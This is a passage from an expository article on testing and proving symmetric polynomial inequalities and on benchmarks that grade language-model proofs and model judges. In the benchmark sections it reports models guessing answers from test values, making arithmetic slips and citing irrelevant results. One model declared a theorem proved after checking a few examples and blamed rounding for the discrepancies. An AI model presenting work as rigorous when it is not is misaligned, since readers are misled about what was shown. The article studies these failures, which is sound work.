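For non-negative inputs, Cirtoaje quotes a condition that Le Huu Dien Khue posted without proof on a web forum in 2008. It is the same condition when p > 1, but only requires r ≥ 2(p − 1) when p ≤ 1. The principle proves this too. The point (0, 1, 1) shows that r cannot be smaller than 2(p − 1). If r ≥ 2(p − 1) and p ≤ 1, the square bracket above expands to t² + 2(1 − p)t + r + 2 − 2p, which has no negative coefficient. The remaining test points are (t, 1, 0), where the difference is at least (t − 1)²[(t + 1)² − pt], which is non-negative because (t + 1)² ≥ 4t.

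It would be a mistake to skip the points (t, 1, 0). Sun states the principle for non-negative inputs without the word "non-zero", so that for a quartic in three variables only points with two equal coordinates would need a test. That version is false. The quartic

(s − 3q)² − 0.04q² + abc(a + b + c)

is positive at (1, 0, 0) and at (t, 1, 1) for every t ≥ 0, but at (5, 2, 0) it is 1 − 4 + 0 = −3. Sun quotes the principle only for comparison, and his own theorem does not depend on it.

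### How far the reduction goes

The half-degree principle saves the most work when there are many variables and the degree is low. Testing a symmetric homogeneous quartic in 100 real variables reduces to testing points where some of the coordinates equal x and the rest equal y. There are 50 ways to split the coordinates, and each gives a polynomial in x and y that we can reduce to one variable by rescaling. Riener points out that, for a fixed degree, the work grows only polynomially with the number of variables.

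With few variables and a high degree there is no saving. As *Symbolic Computation with Symmetric Polynomials in Real Algebraic Geometry* (2025) observes, once half the degree reaches the number of variables, every point already has few enough distinct coordinates to be on the list. For three variables this happens at degree 6, where the square of abc can appear and the argument about linear functions breaks down. Writing p for a + b + c, an example is

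(36abc − p³)² + p²(36q − 11p²)² − 0.001p⁶.

If the variables are non-negative and not all zero, this expression is positive whenever two of them are equal or one is zero. At (1, 2, 3), both squared terms are zero and the expression is about −46.7.

Some special families behave better. Sun considers inequalities that compare three symmetric sums of the same degree, with exponents that become steadily more even, such as (9, 0, 0), (7, 1, 1) and (3, 3, 3). The claim is that the first sum plus the third is at least twice the second. Sun's theorem, from September 2026, is that such an inequality holds for all positive a, b and c if it holds at (t, 1, 1) for every positive t, whatever the degree. For the exponents just given, the inequality is

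a⁹ + b⁹ + c⁹ + 3a³b³c³ ≥ 2abc(a⁶ + b⁶ + c⁶).

At (t, 1, 1), the left side minus the right side is

(t − 1)²(t⁷ + 2t⁶ + t⁵ − t³ − 2t² + 2).

When t ≥ 1, the second factor is positive because t⁷ ≥ t³ and 2t⁶ ≥ 2t². When t < 1, it is positive because it equals (1 − t²)(2 − t³) + 2t⁶ + t⁷. The proof of the general theorem is long and very recent, but Sun also proves this example directly.

Checking the inequality along the line (t, 1, 1) requires testing all positive t, not just values near the equality case t = 1. With exponents (4, 1, 0), (3, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 1), the difference on this line is a positive multiple of (t − 1)²(t² + t − 1). It is never negative near t = 1, so the second-order test passes along this line, but the inequality fails for every positive t below about 0.618.

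### One sample point per cell

Finitely many test points can settle a polynomial inequality in one variable. A polynomial in t can change sign only at a root, so its roots divide the line into intervals on which the sign is constant. Checking the roots and one point from each interval determines the sign for every t. Sturm's theorem makes this exact by counting the roots in any interval using arithmetic on the coefficients.

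The earlier quartic, (s − 1.5q)² − 0.01q², is a good illustration. At (1, 1, t) it equals

(t² − 3.2t + 0.4)(t² − 2.8t + 0.6),

which has roots at about 0.130, 0.234, 2.566 and 3.070. They divide the non-negative numbers into five intervals. Sample points at t = 0, 0.2, 1, 3 and 4 give 0.24, −0.016, 2.16, −0.24 and 19.44. Of the three points in the cubic test, (1, 1, 0) is t = 0, (1, 1, 1) is t = 1, and (1, 0, 0) is the direction that (1, 1, t) approaches as t goes to infinity. Each lands in one of the three positive intervals, and both negative intervals go untested.

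Cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which programs in the previous section used to refute false steps, extends this idea to several variables. For the circle x² + y² = 1, the algorithm first finds the values of x at which the number of points where a vertical line meets the circle changes, which are −1 and 1. These cut the x-axis into five pieces, two of them single points. A vertical line between x = −1 and x = 1 crosses the circle twice, so the strip between them has five cells: below the circle, on its lower half, inside it, on its upper half and above it. The lines x = −1 and x = 1 are divided into three cells each, and the two outer regions are one cell each. This divides the plane into 13 cells, and x² + y² − 1 has the same sign throughout each.

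To prove an inequality, a program builds the cells from the polynomials in the hypotheses and the claim, so testing one sample point determines whether each holds throughout that cell. The cells cover the domain, so testing one point in each leaves no case unchecked. Unlike an ordinary spot check, this method computes where the signs can change before choosing the points.

The drawback is the number of cells. Eliminating each variable requires comparing polynomials in pairs, which roughly squares the size of the problem. For m polynomials of degree at most d in n variables, *Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition with Equational Constraints* (2019) puts the worst case at around (2dm) raised to the power 2^O(n). For a single polynomial of degree 5, 2dm = 10. If the exponent is just 2ⁿ, the formula gives 10⁴ for two variables, 10⁸ for three and 10³² for five.

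*The complexity of cylindrical algebraic decomposition with respect to polynomial degree* (2016) notes that this growth can occur even with simple polynomials, each involving only about two of the variables. The order in which the algorithm handles the variables can also greatly change the number of cells. In an example from *Explainable AI Insights for Symbolic Computation* (2023), one order produces 57 cells and the other three.

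Other exact methods scale better in theory. *Algorithms in Real Algebraic Geometry* (2014) explains that the doubly exponential lower bound comes from formulas that alternate many times between "for every" and "there exists". Checking an inequality only requires deciding whether a counterexample exists. Some algorithms can decide questions like this, with a fixed number of alternations, in time singly exponential in the number of variables. Most look for critical points, where the slope of a suitable function is zero.

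### Identities pass random tests for a reason

An identity is a claim that two expressions are always equal. Random tests are far more reliable for polynomial identities than for inequalities. In one variable, a non-zero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, so two polynomials of degree at most d that agree at d + 1 points are the same polynomial. In several variables, agreement on a grid with d + 1 values of each variable is a proof. For example, consider

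a³ + b³ + c³ − 3abc = (a + b + c)(a² + b² + c² − ab − bc − ca).

Both sides have degree 3, so four values of each variable are enough, which makes 64 exact evaluations.

The Schwartz–Zippel lemma shows that far fewer random tests are nearly as good. If P is a non-zero polynomial of total degree d, and we choose each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set of N numbers, then P is zero at the chosen point with probability at most d/N. If the identity above were false, a random test with whole numbers from 1 to 1000 would miss the error with probability at most 3/1000. Ten independent tests would all miss it with probability below 10⁻²⁵.

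The degree of a polynomial inequality doesn't tell us how many random tests are enough to catch a false one. A false polynomial identity fails at almost every point, but the region where a false inequality fails can be as small as we like, even when the degree is low. For example, the claim (t − 0.3)² ≥ 10⁻¹² has degree 2, and for t between 0 and 1 it fails only on an interval of length 0.000002. A random t lands there about twice in a million attempts, and replacing 10⁻¹² with a smaller positive number makes this even rarer.

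More variables make a small region much harder to hit. Suppose six variables each range from 0 to 1, and an inequality fails only inside a cube of side 0.1. The volume of the cube is 0.1⁶, or one millionth, so 100,000 independent random points all miss it with probability

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905.

A tester would therefore miss the failure about 90% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it takes about three million points. The same chance would take about 300 points with two variables and about 30 billion with ten.

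These odds apply to blind sampling. A false claim such as

(x₁ − 0.3)² + (x₂ − 0.3)² + … + (x₆ − 0.3)² ≥ 0.0025

fails only in a ball that fits inside such a cube, and 100,000 random points miss it more than 99% of the time. The numerical minimisation in the previous section would find it almost immediately, because the slope leads straight to the centre.

Sampling can prove an inequality if we also know how fast the expression can change. For example, we can prove that t⁴ − t + 0.5 > 0 for all t from 0 to 1 by checking the 101 points 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The smallest value at these points is about 0.0275. The slope, 4t³ − 1, is never steeper than 3 in either direction, and every other t is within 0.005 of a checked point, so the expression can fall at most 0.015 below its value at that point and stays positive. This method fails at an equality case, because the expression is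 zero there and leaves no margin. The number of points also grows quickly with the number of variables, and a similar grid in six variables has about a trillion.

### Shapiro's inequality

Even a proof of every case up to some n doesn't settle the next one. In 1954 Harold Shapiro proposed that all positive numbers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ satisfy

x₁/(x₂ + x₃) + x₂/(x₃ + x₄) + … + xₙ₋₁/(xₙ + x₁) + xₙ/(x₁ + x₂) ≥ n/2.

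For n = 3 this is Nesbitt's inequality, and for every n the two sides are equal when all the variables are equal. The inequality holds for even n up to 12 and odd n up to 23, though the case n = 23 was settled numerically only in 1989. According to Sadov (2022), in *Beyond Shapiro's problem*, it fails for even n from 14 onwards and odd n from 25 onwards. Someone who checked only n = 3 to 13 would find it true in all eleven cases. Concluding from them that it always holds would be a toy-case error, which means inferring a general inequality from particular cases.

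One counterexample for n = 14 is

(0, 42, 2, 42, 4, 41, 5, 39, 4, 38, 2, 38, 0, 40).

The sum is about 6.999995, below the claimed bound of 7. The variables must be positive, but the sum is continuous at this point, so replacing the two zeros with small enough positive numbers keeps it below 7. A tester who rounded to four decimal places would see 7.0000 and might record another equality case.

This counterexample also refutes the inequality for every larger even n. Repeating the last two numbers of a list at its end keeps all the old terms in the sum and adds only xₙ₋₁/(xₙ₋₁ + xₙ) and xₙ/(xₙ₋₁ + xₙ), which total 1. The claimed bound n/2 also rises by 1, so the new list falls short of it by the same amount as the old one. Therefore, a proof for n = 12 covers all smaller even cases, and a proof for n = 23 covers all smaller odd ones.

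Tests close to the obvious equality case give no warning. Write each variable as 1 + uᵢ, with small uᵢ. The first-order terms of the sum cancel, and the second-order terms are

⅛[(u₁ − u₃)² + (u₂ − u₄)² + … + (uₙ − u₂)²],

which is never negative. For odd n, it is zero only when all the uᵢ are equal, and then the variables are equal too. So for n = 25 the inequality holds at every point close enough to (1, 1, …, 1), even though it is false. For even n, the second-order terms also vanish when the uᵢ alternate between two values, and the sum is then exactly n/2. The counterexample for n = 14 is close to a pattern of this kind, since its entries alternate between small numbers and numbers near 40.

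The original bound is never wrong by more than about 1.1%, however large n becomes. Vladimir Drinfeld found the sharp constant in 1971, and the inequality is true for every n if we multiply the right side by this constant, which is about 0.98913.

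## Correct inequalities with invalid proofs

Testing a true inequality cannot reveal that its proof is invalid. A spot check evaluates statements, but a proof also contains inferences, the steps from one statement to the next. An inference can be invalid even if the statements on both sides of it are true. For example, if someone argues that a² + b² ≥ 2ab because 7 is prime, no choice of a and b will reveal the mistake, since the inequality holds for all real numbers.

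### A proof that covers half the orderings

For positive a, b and c, it is true that

a/b + b/c + c/a ≥ 3.

The product of the three fractions is 1, so the inequality follows from AM-GM, with equality when a = b = c. It also passes the limit tests, because the left side goes to infinity whenever one variable goes to zero or infinity with the others fixed.

Now consider a different proof. "By symmetry, assume that a ≥ b ≥ c, and write b = c + u and a = c + u + v, where u and v are non-negative. Multiplying the difference between the two sides by abc gives

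ab² + bc² + ca² − 3abc = c(u² + uv + v²) + u³ + u²v,

and no term on the right is negative."

The algebra is correct, but the appeal to symmetry is invalid because the expression is only cyclic. Swapping two variables can change its value, which is about 3.83 at (3, 2, 1) and about 4.17 at (3, 1, 2). The proof therefore covers a ≥ b ≥ c and its two rotations, b ≥ c ≥ a and c ≥ a ≥ b, but not the other three orderings, which include the one at (3, 1, 2).

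To complete the proof, we also need the case a ≥ c ≥ b. Writing c = b + u and a = b + u + v turns the same difference into

b(u² + uv + v²) + u³ + 2u²v + uv².

This is non-negative too, but it is a different polynomial, and nothing in the first calculation guaranteed its sign.

The same mistake can "prove" a false inequality. If a ≥ b ≥ c, then

a²b + b²c + c²a ≥ ab² + bc² + ca²,

because the difference is (a − b)(b − c)(a − c). Both sides are cyclic, so a careless author could again assume this ordering "by symmetry" and claim the result for all positive numbers. At (1, 2, 3) the left side is 23 and the right side is 25.

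A reader can test an inference indirectly by writing out and evaluating the claim it depends on, here that swapping two variables changes nothing, or by applying the same step elsewhere and checking whether it leads to something false. If the inference fails either test, the proof needs another argument, but the original inequality may still be true.

Sometimes the claim behind a bad inference happens to be true. Sheng and colleagues give an example in which the task is to find the largest C for which all positive a and b with a + b = 1 satisfy

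(a + 1/a)² + (b + 1/b)² ≥ C.

OpenAI's o4-mini inferred that any interior extremum must be at a = 1/2 because the left side is symmetric about that point. It then gave the value 25/2 and cited the second derivative as confirmation of a minimum. The answer is right, the only extremum is at 1/2, and the second derivative there is positive, but symmetry does not rule out other extrema. The expression (a − b)² − 2(a − b)⁴ is also symmetric and has a local minimum of zero at a = b = 1/2, yet it is about −0.18 at a = 0.9 and b = 0.1.

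The missing reason is convexity. The second derivative of (x + 1/x)² is 2 + 6/x⁴, which is always positive, so the left side cannot have a second minimum. When the researchers asked o4-mini to criticise its own solution, it identified the gap and supplied this argument.

### Right answers from test values

IneqMath measures the difference between finding an answer and proving it. IMO-level medallists wrote its 200 test problems, and a separate group of experts had to approve each one unanimously. One of its training examples, however, has a strict inequality sign where it needs a non-strict one.

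Every problem has a short answer that a computer can check. In 96 problems the task is to find the best constant, and in the other 104 it is to choose the relation between two expressions from ≤, ≥, =, <, > and "none of the above". The instructions also ask for clear and rigorous steps. A solver can guess the answer to either kind of problem by trying test values.

One of the published problems asks for the smallest C such that all positive x, y and z with x + y + z = 1 satisfy

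xy(y + 4z) + yz(z + 4x) + zx(x + 4y) ≤ C.

Setting all three variables to 1/3 gives 5/9, which is the right answer, but this only proves that C cannot be smaller than 5/9. A complete proof must also show that the left side never exceeds 5/9.

The left side expands to xy² + yz² + zx² + 12xyz. Since it is cyclic, we can choose which variable lies between the other two, although we cannot choose the whole ordering. Suppose it is x. Then

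xy² + yz² + zx² + xyz ≤ x(y + z)²,

because the right side minus the left is z(y − x)(x − z). Since y + z = 1 − x, the right side is x(1 − x)², which is at most 4/27. The remaining 11xyz is at most 11/27 by AM-GM, and the total is 15/27, or 5/9.

A model that skips these steps and substitutes 1/3 for each variable gets the same answer. Without the terms 4z, 4x and 4y, the same shortcut gives 1/9, but the correct constant is 4/27. The problem without those terms is the cyclic inequality from the section on equality cases, with the variables scaled to sum to 1.

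For a relation problem, two points can eliminate most of the options. One problem compares

(a + √(ab) + ∛(abc))/3 and ∛(a · (a+b)/2 · (a+b+c)/3)

for positive a, b and c. At (1, 1, 1) both are 1, which rules out < and >. At (1, 4, 16) the first is about 2.33 and the second about 2.60, which rules out = and ≥. Only ≤ and "none of the above" remain. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 tried these points and a few others, then correctly chose ≤ without proving anything. Guessing at random would be right one time in six, and always choosing the most common relation would be right 26% of the time.

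Test values can also lead to a wrong answer if the arithmetic is wrong. For non-negative a, b and c, another problem compares

a/(4b²+bc+4c²) + b/(4c²+ca+4a²) + c/(4a²+ab+4b²)

with 1/(a + b + c). The correct relation is ≥. GPT-4o mini calculated the left side at (0, 1, 2) as 5/16, which is less than 1/3, and concluded that neither direction always holds. The left side is actually 1/16 + 1/2 = 9/16.

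### How IneqMath checks the steps

Sheng and colleagues used five language-model judges, each with specific instructions, to find out which right answers came with a valid argument. One judge compared the final answer with the correct one, and the other four each checked the steps for a particular flaw. A solution counted as correct overall only if it passed all five.

- **Toy cases:** the solution draws a general conclusion from particular values or limits.
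- **Logical gaps:** it makes a substantial claim without justification, such as "a numerical check confirms the minimum" with no check shown.
- **Approximation:** it replaces an exact value with a decimal in a way that affects the argument.
- **Computation:** it gets arithmetic wrong. For this, the judge extracts the numerical equations and writes Python code to check them.

The toy-case judge's instructions allow special values for exploring a problem, verifying an equality case, testing whether a constant is sharp or showing that an inequality fails. They prohibit inferring from such values that an inequality holds everywhere.

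For example, one solution tries to find the minimum of

(a/(b+c))² + b/(c+a) + (c/(a+b))².

The solution gives the values 1 at (1, 1, 1) and 2 at (0, 1, 1), then concludes that the minimum is 1. The judge correctly rejects this argument, but the answer is right and has a short proof. Since t² ≥ t − 1/4 for every t, the expression is at least a/(b+c) + b/(c+a) + c/(a+b) − 1/2, which is at least 1 by Nesbitt's inequality.

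The researchers compared the judges with human labels on 80 solutions using F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The final-answer judge scored 1.00, the logical-gap and approximation judges 0.96 each, the toy-case judge 0.91, and the computation judge 0.80. The toy-case judge disagreed with the human labels on seven solutions, an accuracy of 91.3%. A single model that assessed everything at once agreed poorly with the human labels.

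The paper also gives one example of a mistake by each step judge. In all four, the judge passed a flawed solution. The most striking concerns the smallest C for which all x, y and z between 0 and 1 satisfy

x(x − y)(z − x) ≤ C.

The solution assumes "without loss of generality" that y = z = 1. The expression then becomes −x(1 − x)², which has a maximum of 0 and a minimum of −4/27. The solution gives both values and then concludes that C = 4/27, apparently by dropping the minus sign. The logical-gap judge checked the calculus and accepted the solution.

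The answer 4/27 is correct by luck. The expression equals 4/27 at x = 2/3, y = 0 and z = 1. It is never larger, because it is positive only when x lies strictly between y and z, in either order, and then it is at most x²(1 − x). The same point refutes the assumption about y and z, under which the expression would never be positive. Testing the reduction at this point therefore exposes an error that testing the final answer would miss.

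### The scores of mid-2025 models

Sheng and colleagues tested 29 models. The models in the table had an output limit of 10,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

| Model | Right answer | Right answer and passed all step judges |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 9.5% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% |
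| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0% | 6.0% |

Grok 3 mini gave more correct answers than any other model, but fewer than one in ten of them came with an argument that passed. o3 gave about half as many correct answers, but more than half of them came with an argument that passed. A ranking by answers alone would have put o3, the best prover in the table, well below Grok 3 mini, one of the worst.

The token limit explains some of the low scores. Reasoning models use tokens before they write a solution, so a model can reach the limit without giving an answer, which is probably why Gemini 2.5 Pro did so badly. With more tokens, o3 levelled off at about 31% overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 43% on a sample of 40 problems, and 48% after one round of criticising and revising its own work, a gain of about two problems. Raising o1's limit from 5,000 to 40,000 tokens left its score at 8.0%.

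On average, the models failed the logical-gap check on 85.0% of problems, the toy-case check on 59.7%, the approximation check on 26.9% and the computation check on 6.8%. These averages include some fairly weak chat models. o3 failed the toy-case check on only 6.5% of problems but the logical-gap check on 60.5%, which suggests that models learned to stop arguing from examples sooner than they learned to justify every step. However, some of o3's passes may be unfinished solutions that contained nothing to flag.

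These results are more than a year old, and models have improved so much since then that the percentages are a poor guide to how current models perform. The kinds of error are still relevant, particularly the logical gaps, which First Proof's referees also noticed in 2026.

One of GPT-4o's solutions also shows how an equality case can expose a bad proof of a true inequality. The problem concerns the sides a, b and c of a triangle with a + b + c = 3, and the correct relation is

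a² + b² + c² + 4abc/3 ≥ 13/3.

GPT-4o calculated (1/2)³ as 1/6 instead of 1/8 and concluded that the left side is at least 79/18 (about 4.39). It then evaluated the left side at (1, 1, 1), obtained 13/3 (about 4.33), and reported this as the equality case, even though 13/3 is below the bound it had just derived.

### Proofs marked by people

Because IneqMath relies on model judges, its percentages include their mistakes. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) used human judges. Over four weeks, thirteen judges, all former IMO contestants or finalists in their countries' IMO selection, marked 5,062 proofs by six models. The proofs covered 1,010 competition problems from all areas of olympiad mathematics, and 43% were correct.

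Two people independently marked about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed 90.4% of the time. If each marker is wrong with probability p and their errors are independent, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p². Setting this equal to 0.904 gives p ≈ 5%. Most disagreements arose because one marker had overlooked an error.

The researchers also looked at 112 problems with a final answer, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 gave similar numbers of correct answers. Requiring a valid proof reduced Gemini's score by only 8 percentage points but o3's by almost 30, to 59.5%. People, too, found a gap between answers and proofs, but its size depends heavily on the model. o3 did comparatively well on IneqMath, so the problems and the marking rules clearly matter too.

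The models reported that they could not solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and all but five of those came from o3.

One of the faulty proofs concerns an inequality for positive a, b and c with abc = 1:

(a+b)/(a+b+1) + (b+c)/(b+c+1) + (c+a)/(c+a+1) ≥ 2.

DeepSeek's R1 first used AM-GM to show correctly that the left side is at least 3 − S/3, where S is the sum of the cube roots of a, b and c. It used AM-GM again to show, also correctly, that S ≥ 3, and concluded that 3 − S/3 ≥ 2. But a larger S makes 3 − S/3 smaller, so the last step should be 3 − S/3 ≤ 2, which doesn't prove that the left side is at least 2.

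At (1, 1, 1) the left side and 3 − S/3 are both 2, so the proof passes the equality test. At (8, 1, 1/8) the cube roots are 2, 1 and 1/2, so S is 3.5 and 3 − S/3 is about 1.83. The last link is therefore false, even though the left side of the inequality is about 2.32 there.

The inequality itself is true. Let a = x³, b = y³ and c = z³, so that xyz = 1. Then x³ + y³ ≥ xy(x + y) gives a + b + 1 ≥ xy(x + y + z), so 1/(a+b+1) ≤ z/(x+y+z). Adding the three such bounds shows that the reciprocals sum to at most 1. Each fraction in the inequality is 1 minus one of these reciprocals, so the three fractions sum to at least 2.

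Other errors in the collection would be harder to find by substitution. Grok 3 mini was asked to prove a theorem about all acute triangles. It checked an equilateral triangle and a few numerical examples, attributed the discrepancies to rounding, and declared the theorem proved. This is a toy-case error, although the theorem is true. Numerical tests also can't show that a citation is irrelevant. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same geometry problem from the 2004 IMO shortlist in more than 15 solutions, often to problems unrelated to geometry, and always where it seemed stuck.

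### Which errors a spot check can find

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a finer classification, with ten types of error, in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*. They tested ten models on 200 proof problems from school and university mathematics. The best model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 59.5% of the problems, while o3 solved 32.5% and the January 2025 version of R1 solved 14%.

The ten types differ in how much a spot check can do about them. Most of the examples below come from the paper.

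| Type of error | Example | What a spot check can do |
|---|---|---|
| Logic violation | From a < b and c < d, conclude that a − c < b − d | Refute it: a = 1, b = 2, c = 0, d = 5 gives 1 < −3 |
| Invalid construction | Define f(x) = 1/x for every real x | Refute it at x = 0 |
| Boundary neglect | Call √x differentiable from 0 to 1, endpoints included | Refute it at x = 0, where the slope is infinite |
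| Wrong division into cases | Treat only functions that are always positive, always zero or always negative | Find a missing case, such as f(x) = x |
| Hidden assumption | Swap a limit and an integral without justification | Show that the step can fail elsewhere |
| Proving a weaker claim | Show that the terms of a series go to zero and conclude that the series converges | Show that the step can fail elsewhere |
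| Over-generalisation | Check n = 1, 3 and 5, then claim the result for every n | Nothing, if the result is true |
| Circular reasoning | Use the conclusion as a premise | Nothing, if the conclusion is true |
| Vague argument | Say that a series "obviously" converges | Nothing, if it does converge |
| Incomplete proof | State an induction hypothesis but never prove the next case | Nothing, if the result is true |

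The first three examples each assert something false, so one substitution is enough to refute them. R1's reversed inequality is the same kind of error. The proof that assumed a ≥ b ≥ c is an example of a wrong division into cases, because it omits points such as (3, 1, 2).

When a proof step relies on a hidden assumption or proves a weaker claim than it needs to, a test can show only that the step isn't valid in general. For example, nxⁿ goes to zero as n increases for each x from 0 up to but not including 1. But the area under nxⁿ between 0 and 1 is n/(n + 1), which approaches 1, so swapping the limit and the integral gives the wrong result. The same swap with a different function might still lead to a true conclusion, but the proof would need to justify it. Similarly, showing that the terms of a series go to zero doesn't prove that the sum is finite, because the terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 +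 … go to zero while the sum grows without limit.

A test can catch an error in one proof and miss the same type of error in another. A proof that divides by a − b omits the case a = b, and substituting equal values into that line reveals a division by zero. A proof that covers only 0 < x < 1 also omits cases if its result is stated for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, but if the result also holds at both ends, every statement in the proof passes the test. The reader has to notice that the argument doesn't cover the endpoints.

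Guo and colleagues had a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the errors. People checked its pass-or-fail verdicts on 240 proofs and found high agreement, but they didn't check the error types it assigned. When they disagreed with a verdict, the model had usually been too strict, for example by rejecting the correct use of an unfamiliar theorem. The classification is therefore more useful as a list of errors to look for than as a measure of how often each occurs.

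### How reliable language models are as judges

For most generated proofs, another language model is likely to check the inferences that spot checks cannot reach. The Open Proof Corpus allows a direct test of such judges because its proofs have human marks. On a sample of 292 proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the human mark 89.3% of the time on a single attempt, and 90.8% by majority vote over five attempts. On a single attempt, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 85.4%, o4-mini 83.8% and GPT-4.1 61.4%. Since 36% of the proofs were correct, a judge that rejected every proof would have scored 64%, which is better than GPT-4.1.

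The best of these figures are close to the 90.4% agreement between two human markers. On 560 solutions to problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate contest, GPT-5's accuracy as a judge fell to 83.6% and Gemini's to 70.9%.

Models also tend to miss their own mistakes. Of four models that judged one another's proofs, three were least accurate when judging their own, and o3's accuracy on its own proofs was only 76.9%. This is a reason to use a different model as the judge. Showing the judges an official solution barely helped, and GPT-5's accuracy fell slightly, from 89.3% to 89.0%. This makes sense if the difficulty lies in following the inferences of an unfamiliar argument, since an official solution may use a completely different argument.

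The more recent *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026), a study of how concise and readable generated proofs are, used the open model GPT-OSS-120B to exclude incorrect proofs. The model compared each final answer with the known one, then checked that every step was justified. This filter was 93.5% accurate on 200 solutions, so it misjudged 13.

That 6.5% error rate is probably too low as a general estimate. The problems all had known final answers, which makes solutions easier to judge. The researchers also used GPT-5.4 as the reference and checked by hand only the solutions on which it disagreed with the filter, so an error that both models missed would have counted as a correct verdict. Shared errors do occur. In NVIDIA's preparation for the 2026 IMO, all 24 model judgments accepted the same invalid proof.

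Even an accurate judge can accept many incorrect proofs if most of the proofs it checks are incorrect. Suppose a judge is wrong 10% of the time, on correct and incorrect proofs alike. If 36 of every 100 proofs are correct, it accepts about 32 of them along with 6 of the 64 incorrect ones, so about one accepted proof in six is wrong. If only 5 in 100 are correct, as might happen with very hard problems, it accepts about 4.5 correct proofs and 9.5 incorrect ones, so about two-thirds of the accepted proofs are wrong.

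Selecting the best of several proofs is an easier task. For some problems in the Open Proof Corpus, o4-mini wrote eight proofs each, and on average 26% of them were correct. When o4-mini selected a proof by marking each one as correct or incorrect, or by scoring them, the selected proof was correct about 36% of the time. This rose to 47% when it compared the proofs in pairs. Dekoninck and colleagues found that pairwise comparison kept improving the results as the number of proofs grew, while the other methods stopped improving after about five proofs.

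Guo and colleagues found that prompting models to reflect on specific types of error did not solve the problem, but self-criticism produced small gains on IneqMath.

Spot checks can support a judge because they rely on evaluation instead of an opinion about the argument, but something still has to choose what to evaluate. In one solution given to IneqMath's computation judge, a model had written 0.4 + 0.0294 + 1.6 = 3.1294, when the sum is 2.0294. Python would have caught the error, but the judge extracted only one equation, different from this one, and passed the solution.

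## The tests applied to a research problem

In early February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, published ten questions from their own unpublished research. They kept the answers encrypted until 13 February and invited anyone to try the questions with AI in the meantime. Question 4, from Nikhil Srivastava of the University of California, Berkeley, is an inequality. It asks whether all monic real-rooted polynomials p and q of degree n satisfy

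1/Φ(p ⊞ q) ≥ 1/Φ(p) + 1/Φ(q).

A polynomial is monic if its highest power has coefficient 1, and real-rooted if all its roots are real. The answer is yes. Spot checks find the equality cases quickly, and a short calculation proves the inequality in degrees 2 and 3, but the general proof needs other ideas.

### The two definitions

Φ(p) measures how closely the roots of p are packed. The score of a root r is the sum of 1/(r − s) over the other roots s, and Φ(p) is the sum of the squares of the scores. The roots of x² − 1 are 1 and −1, with scores 1/2 and −1/2, so Φ is 1/2. For x² − 4, whose roots are twice as far apart, Φ is 1/8. If p has a repeated root, Φ(p) is infinite and 1/Φ(p) counts as zero.

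The finite free convolution p ⊞ q of two monic polynomials of degree n is the average of n! polynomials, one for each way to pair the roots of p with the roots of q. Adding the two roots in each pair gives n sums, which are the roots of the monic polynomial for that pairing. For x² − 1 and x² − 4, one pairing gives the sums 3 and −3 and the other gives 1 and −1, so p ⊞ q is the average of x² − 9 and x² − 1, which is x² − 5. J. L. Walsh proved in 1922 that p ⊞ q is real-rooted whenever p and q are.

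The question itself defines p ⊞ q by its coefficients. If p has coefficients aᵢ and q has coefficients bⱼ, counting down from the highest power, the coefficient of xⁿ⁻ᵏ in p ⊞ q is the sum, over all i + j = k, of

aᵢbⱼ · (n − i)!(n − j)! / (n!(n − k)!).

The human solution in *First Proof* also gives the averaging formula, but omits the division by n!. Letting x go to infinity reveals the error, because the leading coefficient comes out as n! instead of 1. The error doesn't affect the proof, because multiplying a polynomial by n! doesn't change its roots. *Finite Free Information Inequalities* (Garza-Vargas, Srivastava and Stier, 2026) gives the formula with the division by n! included.

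### Equality cases in every degree

The inequality passes the scaling test because multiplying all the roots of p and q by t also multiplies the roots of p ⊞ q by t and multiplies every 1/Φ by t².

The first equality case is q = xⁿ. All its roots are zero, so adding them to the roots of p in any pairing leaves those roots unchanged, and p ⊞ xⁿ = p. Since 1/Φ(xⁿ) is zero, both sides of the inequality equal 1/Φ(p).

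In degree 2 the two sides are always equal. If the roots of p are a distance d apart, then 1/Φ(p) = d²/2, and the coefficient formula shows that the squared distances add. In the example above, the squared distances are 4 and 16, and their sum, 20, is the squared distance between the roots of x² − 5. Someone who tested only quadratics would never see a failure, but would also have no evidence for "≥" over "≤".

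The Hermite polynomials give equality in every degree. The first few after degree 1 are x² − 1, x³ − 3x and x⁴ − 6x² + 3. Let H be the one of degree n, and let Hₜ be the monic polynomial whose roots are √t times those of H. Then Hₛ ⊞ Hₜ = Hₛ₊ₜ. Since multiplying the roots by √t multiplies 1/Φ by t, both sides of the inequality equal (s + t)/Φ(H). By the equality rule, every link in a correct chain must therefore be an equality for every pair Hₛ and Hₜ.

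*When Finite Free Curves Split* (2026) proves a converse. When p and q both have n distinct roots, equality holds only for Hermite polynomials, up to shifting and rescaling the roots. Garza-Vargas and colleagues also prove this. Equality at q = xⁿ does not contradict the result, because the roots of xⁿ all coincide.

The inequality can also be checked in the limit of large n. Free probability is a theory of random quantities whose order of multiplication matters, such as very large random matrices. Dan Voiculescu proved an inequality of the same form there, the free Stam inequality, and Garza-Vargas and colleagues recover it from theirs by letting n go to infinity. They multiply Φ by 4/(n(n − 1)²), which does not affect the inequality in any one degree but keeps the values from growing with n. With that factor, a Hermite polynomial whose roots have variance 1 has Φ = 1 in every degree. The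 semicircle distribution, the counterpart of the bell curve in free probability, also has the value 1. A contradiction with Voiculescu's theorem in the limit would have refuted the conjecture. Agreement is weaker evidence, because violations that shrink to zero as n grows would not appear in the limit.

### A proof in degree 3

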